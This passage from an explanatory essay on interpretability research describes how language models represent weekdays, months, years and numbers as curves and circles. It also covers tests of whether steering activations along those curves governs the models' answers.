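$$v_j+0.6\,(v_{j+1}+v_{j-1})+0.3\,(v_{j+2}+v_{j-2})+0.2\,(v_{j+3}+v_{j-3})$$

Because $\cos(x+y)+\cos(x-y)=2\cos x\cos y$, each bracket equals $v_j$ times a number that is the same for every day. The whole expression is $v_j$ multiplied by

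$$1+1.2\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{7}+0.6\cos\tfrac{4\pi}{7}+0.4\cos\tfrac{6\pi}{7}\approx1.25$$

The sine wave with the same period has the same eigenvalue, and the faster waves work out in the same way.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Number of waves | Radius of the circle | Share of the variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 1 | none | none |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.36 | 23% |
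| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.24 | 11% |

The wave with zero cycles has the largest eigenvalue, but it is the same for all days, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The leading pair then consists of the cosine and sine with one cycle per week, which place day $j$ at

$$0.60\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\right)$$

The days lie on a circle in calendar order because nearby days occur together more often than distant ones. If days three apart occurred together most often, a higher-frequency wave would be strongest, and the days would go round the circle in a different order.

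Karkada and colleagues measured months, years and American states rather than weekdays. In 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, the value for two months depended mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and it fell roughly exponentially with that distance. The word embeddings formed the predicted circle, and so did activations from Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, on prompts such as "The month of the year is April". In three dimensions the circle becomes a saddle, because the third component is a wave with two cycles per year. The weaker pairs in the weekday table would bend the weekday circle in the same way. Modell and colleagues had already found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B don't lie flat in a plane.

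The theory predicts the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves well, but usually not the overall size of the shape. Its simple form assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative.

### Curves with two ends

Years don't wrap around, so the first and last rows of their table have neighbours on one side only. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The slowest wave rises from the first year to the last, and the next slowest rises until the middle of the range and then falls. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch, with the earliest and latest years at its ends. The same reasoning applies to a number line.

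If co-occurrence falls off exponentially over a typical distance $\sigma$, the wave with frequency $k_n$ has an amplitude of

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

Faster waves are therefore weaker. The first two components form a smooth arch, and later ones add smaller and smaller ripples, like those on the curve that models use to count the characters in a line. A plot of any two components should trace a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at different rates in two directions. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 do this, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that the years around them break the symmetry.

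The kinks in the curve suggest that it reflects how people write about the years. The wars didn't make those years longer or shorter, but people write about them differently. This is slightly different from Goodfire's description, in which the inner world of a network recapitulates the structure of the outer world.

The ripples are waves of many frequencies, which can add up to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. A probe that computes a weighted sum can therefore read the year from a curve that is far from straight, so its success doesn't show that the model stores years along a single direction. Karkada and colleagues prove that with $r$ components, the squared error of the best such probe falls at least as fast as roughly $1/r$ for a line of values and $1/\sqrt r$ for a map. Their results for the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted decline.

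For the 48 contiguous American states, the table has no exact solution, so the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance and computed the waves numerically. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and the researchers found similar ones in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. In Gemma, they first had to set aside a stronger pattern, unrelated to geography, that separated states whose names take two tokens, such as New York, from the rest.

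The two teams' results for years don't fully agree. If co-occurrence depended only on the gap between two years, every decade should take up the same length of curve. Modell and colleagues found that in GPT-2, recent decades take up much more than earlier ones. The symmetry may be only approximate, or GPT-2 may add something that word counts don't contain. The two teams used different models and periods, so I can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

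### The months without each other

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the month circle depends on how often the months occur together. They set the co-occurrence value for every pair of months to zero, as if the two words appeared together only as often as chance would predict, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the deleted values.

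The rest of the vocabulary explains this. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each seasonal word $i$ is most common at some time of year $t_i$:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

Here $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If the season is the only thing that links the words, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the difference between their times $t_i$ and $t_j$. This is the symmetry we had to assume in the weekday example. The leading eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect when there are many such words. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and loses weaker detail, including the effect of deleting those entries.

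Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. As expected, the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it. Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics behind word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on altered text. Still, the results suggest that a shape can depend on co-occurrence even when its values seldom appear side by side.

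### Correlated words in a crowded space

Word embeddings learn from co-occurrence directly, whereas the usual account of superposition has features that occur independently and interfere as little as possible. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were far from a comprehensive theory for correlated features, some of which had merged in their toy networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this case with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The network gives word $i$ a direction $w_i$ and reconstructs its entry $f_i$ as

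$$\hat f_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU turns negative results into zero and $b_i$ is a learned constant. The sum over the other words is the interference. When words are independent, it is noise, which a negative $b_i$ and the ReLU can filter out. When words are correlated, it can help. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" point partly the same way, the presence of one is evidence for the other.

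The network reconstructed "Beatles" poorly when that was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained it. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in PCA of the raw word lists, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. No two of the month vectors were perpendicular, yet a decoder without the ReLU could recover the months almost completely, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

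How much of this structure appears depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues created twelve features whose correlations run in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is commonly used in training language models, favours the shared structure because it needs smaller weights in total.

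The two theories differ on how the number of dimensions affects the circle. A word embedding trained to reproduce co-occurrence should keep its circle however many dimensions it has, but an autoencoder trained to recover individual words loses the circle once it has enough dimensions. Language models aren't trained to do exactly either of these tasks, but comparing models that differ only in the number of dimensions might show which theory describes them better.

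### Why the shape is not evidence of a calculation

A word-embedding model is a table of numbers that performs no calendar arithmetic, yet its vectors for the months form a circle. GPT-2 has such circles too, though it does about as well as guessing on calendar questions. So even a very clean circle with its values in the right order doesn't show that a model computes with it.

Learning to calculate can also produce these shapes. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one American city to another, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no city was associated with any other. The network still learned a map. A probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an average $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the two map coordinates lowered the network's accuracy on new pairs from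 97.9 to 93.2 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22.4 per cent. A network trained on modular addition gave a similar result for its circles.

Prieto and colleagues call these features value-coding, because a coordinate carries a number that the network needs. Presence-coding features, by contrast, register only whether something is present, such as the word "January". They suggest telling the origins apart by checking whether the arrangement matches the correlations in the data. The month circle does match, but the city map can't, because its data contain no such correlations.

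This check is more informative when the correlations cannot explain a shape, because the shape then probably serves a calculation. A shape that they can explain may serve one too, but only an intervention can show that it does. For example, text statistics are enough to account for circles of days and months, yet Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B read the starting day from such a circle.

The theory based on word counts also explains less about most latent variables. It predicts where the words "August" and "February" should lie, but the sum of 14 in a question about those months appears nowhere in the text. A model might place the sum on circles it already has for number words, or training might build new ones because the calculation needs them, and word co-occurrence does not predict which.

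### Shapes that change within a prompt

Word embeddings give a word the same position wherever it occurs, while a language model adjusts that position to the context. For example, "May" lies off the circle of months in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they fitted the plane. In Gemma, "May" stays out of place through all the layers when it is the whole prompt, but when it follows "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper place over successive layers. The theory doesn't explain how the layers do this.

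It also doesn't cover shapes that exist only in the prompt. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Park and others in which the prompt was a random walk over a grid, moving at each step to a neighbouring point. As the model processed the prompt, its activations took on the shape of the grid, accurate at the centre and warped at the edges. Karkada and colleagues found that their equations for a grid give the same distortion. They suggest that the model works out co-occurrence from the prompt, by a process similar to the one that shapes word embeddings during training. This is still a hypothesis, because different mechanisms could produce the same distortion.

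## Whether the shape of a representation governs behaviour

Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving an activation from one day's place on the weekday circle to another's. The experiment needs only those seven places, so it provides little evidence about the curve that joins them. If the curve itself matters, an activation halfway between two days should produce a sensible intermediate answer, and a path that leaves the curve should produce odd answers. In May 2026 Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by moving activations gradually from one value to another and recording the model's outputs along the way.

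### One curve for activations, another for answers

All four of their main tasks are addition problems for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Example | Prompts | Shape of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | four days after Monday | 49 | loop |
| Months | four months after January | 84 | loop |
| Letters | two letters after M | 48 | open curve |
| Ages | Bob's age, if Alice is 40 and Bob is five years older | 909 | open curve |

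The team took the layer 28 activation at the last token of each prompt and reduced it to 64 numbers with PCA. They then averaged the results for all prompts with the same correct answer to get a centroid for each answer. Wednesday's centroid, for example, includes "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". They joined the centroids with a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces.

They drew a second curve in behaviour space, where each point is a probability distribution over outputs. In the weekday task a point has eight numbers, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. To measure how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ are, they used the Hellinger distance:

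$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the two distributions over them are $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $q=(0.1,\,0.9)$. Their square roots are about $(0.949,\,0.316)$ and $(0.316,\,0.949)$, which differ by 0.632 in each place, so the distance is $\sqrt{\tfrac12(0.4+0.4)}\approx0.63$. The square roots make the distance more sensitive to changes in small probabilities. Raising an answer from 0 to 10 per cent moves the distribution a distance of 0.23, while raising it from 40 to 50 per cent moves it only 0.07.

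The model's output distributions for weekdays also form a loop. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and spreads the rest over nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have overlapping distributions. The circle in the activations was already known, but Wurgaft and colleagues describe the loop in the outputs as new.

### Matching distances

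If the two curves reflect the same structure, a long stretch of one should correspond to a long stretch of the other. The team measured the distance along each curve between pairs of points and correlated the two sets of distances. They then repeated this using straight-line distances between the activations.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
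|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because part of the agreement comes from the method. If two curves pass through the ages from 10 to 100 in order and in fairly even steps, distance along each curve grows with the difference in age, so the two sets of distances will have a correlation close to 1 whatever the shapes of the curves. The correlation of 0.999 for ages therefore shows that the steps are fairly even in both spaces, but it doesn't show that the curves bend alike. Straight-line distance can't keep growing like this on a curve that bends back and forth. For weekdays, months and letters, the team also added points between the centroids, and those points exist only on the fitted curves.

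### Around the curve or straight across

The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the activations. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the centroids of the starting and final values, $u_0$ and $u_1$ their intrinsic coordinates along the curve, and $s$ the function that turns a coordinate into a point on it. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two kinds of path are

$$\pi_{\text{linear}}(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1$$

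$$\pi_{\text{manifold}}(t)=s\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big)$$

Linear steering averages the two activations, while manifold steering averages their coordinates and so stays on the curve. The team placed 50 points along each path, inserted each point into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the task became more probable in total than any single answer.

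They measured how far each output lay from the nearest point of the behaviour curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$. For the two distributions in the example above, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51. They call the total of these distances along a path the path's energy. A path with low energy produces outputs like those the model gives without intervention.

| Task | Energy, along the curve | Energy, straight path |
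|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve had about 2.8 times less energy than linear steering. However, the two methods differ in more than the path. Manifold steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, whereas linear steering overwrote the whole activation with an average. Some of the extra energy may come from losing the rest of the activation. Testing a straight path through the same 64 components would have separated the two effects.

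### From answers back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 output distributions spaced evenly along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from a straight line between the two centroids. An optimizer then bent the line, without using the location of the activation curve, until the outputs matched the chosen distributions.

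The paths it found lay closer to the activation curve than straight lines did. The team measured this closeness with an $R^2$ that equals 1 when a path lies exactly on the curve.

| Task | $R^2$, path found from the outputs | $R^2$, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The match with the activation curve was not guaranteed. Many different paths would have given the same weekday outputs, because the optimizer could adjust 32 components at every point and each output has only seven numbers that can vary freely. However, the score excludes directions in which the activation curve barely extends, so a path could drift in those directions without penalty. For ages, the recovered path resembles the curve only loosely. The optimizer had half of the 64 dimensions in which the curve lies, which may have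 been too few for a curve through 91 values, but that is a guess.

### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all of these paths as shortest routes under different definitions of length. A Riemannian metric is a rule for how much a small step costs at each point of a space and in each direction. With the rule written as a matrix $G(h)$ at activation $h$, the length of a path $\pi$ is

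$$L=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^{\top}\,G(\pi(t))\,\dot\pi(t)}\;dt$$

where $\dot\pi$ is the direction and speed of travel. The shortest path between two points under a given metric is called a geodesic.

The flat metric is $G=I$, the identity matrix. Every step has its ordinary length, so the shortest path is a straight line, as in linear steering.

The density metric makes a step expensive where natural activations are rare:

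$$G(h)=\frac{1}{\alpha\,e^{-E(h)}+\beta}\,I$$

The term $e^{-E(h)}$ is large where the model's activations cluster and close to zero where there are none, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Suppose $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, and $e^{-E(h)}$ is 1 on a weekday circle of radius one and 0 elsewhere. A step off the circle then counts as $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long as the same step on it. The distance from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 units around the circle and 1.95 straight across, but the straight route's weighted length is about 6.2. The shortest path under this weighting therefore follows the circle, as in manifold steering.

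The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the output:

$$G(h)=J(h)^{\top}\,g\,J(h)+\epsilon I$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output probability changes with each coordinate of the activation. The matrix $g$ measures distance between outputs, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives steps that leave the output unchanged a nonzero length.

This last metric gives the path through Tuesday and Wednesday only if distance is measured along the behaviour curve. If the path can pass through any distribution, the most direct route from "probably Monday" to "probably Thursday" lowers Monday's probability and raises Thursday's without making Tuesday or Wednesday likely. The team's "teleportation" is close to this route. The team uses "natural" to mean similar to the outputs on ordinary prompts, where the model doesn't split its probability between Monday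 and Thursday.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the density and pullback metrics give approximately the same paths. Their experimental evidence for this is limited to the $R^2$ values above, because they fitted splines and ran an optimizer instead of computing geodesics from the formulas. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) keeps their energy measure but learns the activation surface without labels.

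### A grid of nouns and a car on a hill

The order of weekdays and letters appears throughout the training text. To test an arrangement that does not, Wurgaft and colleagues used random walks, following Park and others. They assigned nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the 25 positions of a five-by-five grid and generated walks of 2,048 words that never returned immediately to the previous position. The model receives only the list of nouns, yet it learns to predict the current word's neighbours on the grid.

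They averaged the last activation of each prompt by grid position and fitted the smoothest surface through the averages, with row and column as its two intrinsic coordinates. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the matching surface of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along the row coordinate moved the predicted position only vertically, and steering along the column coordinate moved it only horizontally. Steering along straight paths again produced jumps. A nine-by-nine cylinder gave similar results, with correlations of 0.99 for distances along the surface and 0.81 for straight-line distances.

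Karkada and colleagues attribute the circle of months to how words occur together in training text. No training text places "film" next to "rain" on a grid, so the match between activations and outputs in this case must arise while the model reads the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues take this to suggest that the layout of the activations constrains the outputs, wherever the layout came from.

Their last example is a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the fitted curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight line made the car blurred or ambiguous before it jumped to its destination. The correlations were 0.99 for the curve and 0.06 for straight lines, but they are weak evidence because the team computed the network's "output distribution" over positions from the activation itself, using its distance from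 the average activation for each position. The two curves were therefore bound to agree to some extent. The frames are better evidence because a separate part of the network generates them.

### Smooth in layer 28, stepwise in layer 2

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes seven clusters in a rough circle for the weekday task. The spline fills in the curve between the clusters. Gupta and colleagues questioned this part of the curve in October 2026. They argue that the weekday ring fails the "continuous manifold assumption", their name for the idea that every point on such a curve stands for a meaningful value of the concept.

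They built their ring the same way, with a spline through seven centroids, but mainly from sentences that just mention a day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." A calendar question pushes the model to name a day, which might itself make the representation look discrete. Weekday names had 74 per cent of the probability at the answer position in the calendar prompts, compared with 2 per cent at the end of the plain sentences.

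For a sentence with activation $a$ and stated day $s$, they replaced the activation at the weekday token in layer 2 with

$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c_s$$

where $c_s$ is that day's centroid and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the ring. This moves the day without erasing the rest of the sentence. As they went around the ring at constant speed, the model's output changed in steps. It stayed nearly the same close to each day and changed rapidly in between. The contrast became sharper in each later stretch of layers. When they steered in layer 28 instead, the output changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

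The same difference appeared on the calendar prompts, but there the early intervention is at the weekday token and the late one is at the answer position, so the comparison changes both layer and token position. Steering at the weekday token gave the right answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position had no success until layer 18 and reached 83 per cent by layer 31. So the early ring holds the starting day, an input variable, and the late ring holds the answer, an output variable. A model could treat the starting day as seven separate states and the answer as something graded. The steps in layer 2 are therefore compatible with the smooth curve in layer 28, but they show that one can't infer the behaviour at layer 2 from the curve at layer 28.

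### Activation plateaus

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a tiny change in layer 2 affects layer 28, at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre of a disc. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and the low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

Their interpretation relies on earlier findings about stable regions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. These regions, which researchers call activation plateaus, appear during training and become clearer in larger models. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports no such plateaus around artificial activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features. Low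 sensitivity may therefore be a sign that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces. By that standard, the model normally produces activations like those for the seven days, but not like the points between them.

The strength of this evidence depends on the direction of the change. The figures below compare sensitivity between days with sensitivity at the days themselves.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions together |
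|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 times | 1.12 times |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |

The large values in the first column explain the steps. But the argument that points between the days are unnatural depends mostly on the second column, where the difference is 12 per cent in Llama and almost zero in GPT-2 XL.

Gupta and colleagues still found seven peaks after removing all weekday tokens from the output, although the effect was smaller. They were testing a simpler explanation, that the output has to jump from one day name to the next because the vocabulary contains seven of them. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely had nothing to do with weekdays.

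Nobody knows for certain why plateaus exist. One theory is that they come from suppressing interference, which a model needs to do when it computes with concepts stored in superposition. If the model suppresses interference while keeping the real signals, it should react more to a change along one concept's direction than to an equally large change split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction on six models. They pushed activations in an early layer along directions such as gender and wealth, and along mixtures of the two, until the later layers reacted strongly.

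They summarized the results with an exponent $p$. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to go

$$2^{\frac12-\frac1p}$$

times as far as either one alone. For $p=2$ this is 1, so only the size of the change matters. They measured 2.4 for gender and wealth in Gemma-2-9B, which means that the mixture has to go about 6 per cent further. The average over such concept directions was about 2.3, while random directions gave about 2. The effect is small but it agrees with the theory.

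If models correct errors in this way, the later layers may pull an activation between Monday and Tuesday towards the nearer day, which would produce steps. But error correction doesn't have to make a variable discrete, because a model could suppress deviations from a curve and still preserve every position along it. Heimersheim also co-wrote the weekday paper and the 2024 work on stable regions, so confirmation from another group would be useful.

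### Looking for something between the days

Sensitivity is indirect evidence that points between the days mean something. If they do, some text should produce activations at those points, and Gupta and colleagues looked for such text in three ways.

Gupta and colleagues began with the time of day, which Engels and colleagues had found to shift a weekday slightly around the ring. Using explicit clock times, they saw the same kind of shift, but it was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much. 99.8 per cent of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the ring.

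They then tested whether the small shift affects the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day. If the ring represented continuous time, moving halfway to an adjacent day would change the time by twelve hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. A change of the same size along the part of the early–late difference that lies off the ring moved the prediction by −1.8 hours towards early and +1.1 hours towards late. The model represents the time of day, but not as a position on the weekday ring.

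Uncertainty about the day might also place an activation between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". In 6,720 prompts of this kind, activations mostly stayed on the spoke of one day or the other. As the wording became more balanced, their average distance from the centre fell by 21 to 27 per cent, but their angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. The average over such prompts could still lie between the days, where few individual activations do, which is a risk for any method that uses centroids. The activations formed two clearly separate groups when the days were two or three apart. The spokes of adjacent days are too close together to tell whether the activations separate, although a point in between would make most sense for those days.

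Wurgaft and colleagues had found a compatible result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When asked to add a number of up to 20 to a weekday, the model became less certain as the number grew. The centroids for small and large numbers formed separate circles, and steering around a circle kept the days in order while the answers became more spread out. In both experiments, uncertainty has its own dimension, separate from position around the ring.

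Finally, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days, so a plot of them would look like a filled ring. To see where the scatter came from, the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without turning them around the ring.

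This is good evidence that naming a day puts the model in one of seven states, but weaker evidence that nothing can put it between them. Every excerpt ends in the name of a day, so the sample excludes text that conveys a time without naming a day, such as a description of the night between Sunday and Monday.

### What smoothness near the output can show

A toy model helps in weighing the two sets of results. Put the seven days evenly on a circle of radius one. Let each day's logit be ten times the extent of the activation along that day's direction, and give one unrelated token a constant logit of 3. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

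| Position of the activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Halfway to Thursday, around the circle | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Halfway to Thursday, straight across | 4% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 52% |

Steering around the circle moves the probability smoothly from day to day, while steering straight across gives most of it to an unrelated token. The reverse test would also succeed, because the output probabilities in this toy model determine where the activation lies in the plane. But the model only compares an activation with seven fixed directions. It does not use values between Monday and Tuesday, and it would behave the same if no text ever produced such a value.

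Llama is more complicated than the toy example because it has four more layers after layer 28. But the example shows that most of the pattern in the weekday experiment can arise from converting activations into probabilities. Smooth outputs under late steering are therefore poor evidence that a model represents intermediate values. They are still good evidence that a straight path between two activations can pass through a region where the model's answers make no sense, so anyone steering a model near its output has reason to follow the curve.

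The two teams also agree on more than their titles suggest. Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circle as spurious, and on both accounts moving an activation from one day's centroid to another's changes the day. They disagree about the arcs between centroids, which matters for the proposal by Wurgaft and colleagues to use intrinsic coordinates as the units of causal analysis. For weekdays in the early layers, such a coordinate seems to have only seven meaningful values, which would make it a label that also records which days are neighbours rather than a continuous quantity.

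Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They studied only one concept, the days of the week, and because there are just seven days, discrete states are more likely for it than for almost any other concept. They say it isn't yet clear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The spline is only a guess about the route between two days, and there might be a smoother route outside the disc they measured. Engels and Michaud, and Thomas Fel from the manifold-steering team, commented on a draft. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication.

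### What a continuous variable would have to pass

The weekday tests suggest checks for a variable that is supposed to be continuous, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues propose to study next. Each input with an intermediate value should produce an activation at an intermediate position, rather than the inputs doing so only on average. The shifts should be clearly larger than those caused by irrelevant words. Moving an activation along the curve in an early layer should change later outputs by about the right amount, and by more than an equally large move in another direction. Sensitivity should be fairly even along the curve, without a dip at each named value.

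The car in the valley comes closest so far to meeting the requirements. Its position is continuous, the video frames cover the range, and steering produces pictures of the car at positions in between. However, the network is a small image model, and nobody has measured its sensitivity along the curve. For models that process both images and text, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a test with pictures that morph gradually, for example from yellow through orange to red. The representations also changed gradually, although training on language could have forced them into separate categories. This meets the first requirement but not the ones about steering.

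Language models may also hold continuous variables, such as beliefs, which researchers have steered along fitted curves. Ages are less clearly continuous, because almost all text gives them in whole years. The 0.999 for ages could come from 91 separate states in a row just as well as from a continuous scale.

Some ordered variables may not form a curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compares four ordered variables, including the depth of nested brackets and the size of a number, in three open models. Variables that a model can read from the current token formed one-dimensional curves. Those it must compute from several positions or from the meaning of the text had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Many latent variables are of this second kind.

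## The hidden sum in arithmetic and calendar questions

In the August question, Llama-3.1-8B represents the hidden sum, 14, on several circles at once. It uses the same circles when it adds plain numbers.

### Numbers as angles

Take a circle with ten evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to 9, and count around it. The number 14 lands on mark 4 after one full turn. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ lies at

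$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

so its angle gives the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. Such a pair of coordinates is called a Fourier feature. To add two numbers, one adds their angles, which amounts to rotating the first point by the angle of the second. For 6 + 8, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
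| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, the same as 144° | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The first three circles determine only the last digit, and the circle of period 100 identifies the sum as 14. The small circles still help, because 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle but on opposite sides of the smallest. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that models have the small circles for this reason, though it calls the question open. One experiment supports the suggestion. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

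A network works with coordinates, not angles, and to rotate a point it needs identities such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

The right-hand side multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's. A weighted sum can't do that, so the non-linear parts of the model probably do the multiplication.

### The helix and the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, solved 80.5 per cent of the sums, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 98.0 per cent.

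They began with GPT-J's activations for single numbers. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out, and the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation at a number $a$:

$$h_a=C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

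Here $C$ is a matrix of fitted coefficients. With a single period, the point traces a helix, circling as it moves steadily forward. Kantamneni and Tegmark used four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), so $B(a)$ has nine entries. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the activation the helix predicts for a different number. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. The table compares the largest rise at any layer with the rise from three other replacements.

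| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial in $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than nine principal components, even though no other nine directions capture more of the variation. For multiplication and division it does worse, so the activations must contain something that these tasks require and the helix leaves out.

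The proposed method of addition is called the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small transformers trained only on modular addition. It has four steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
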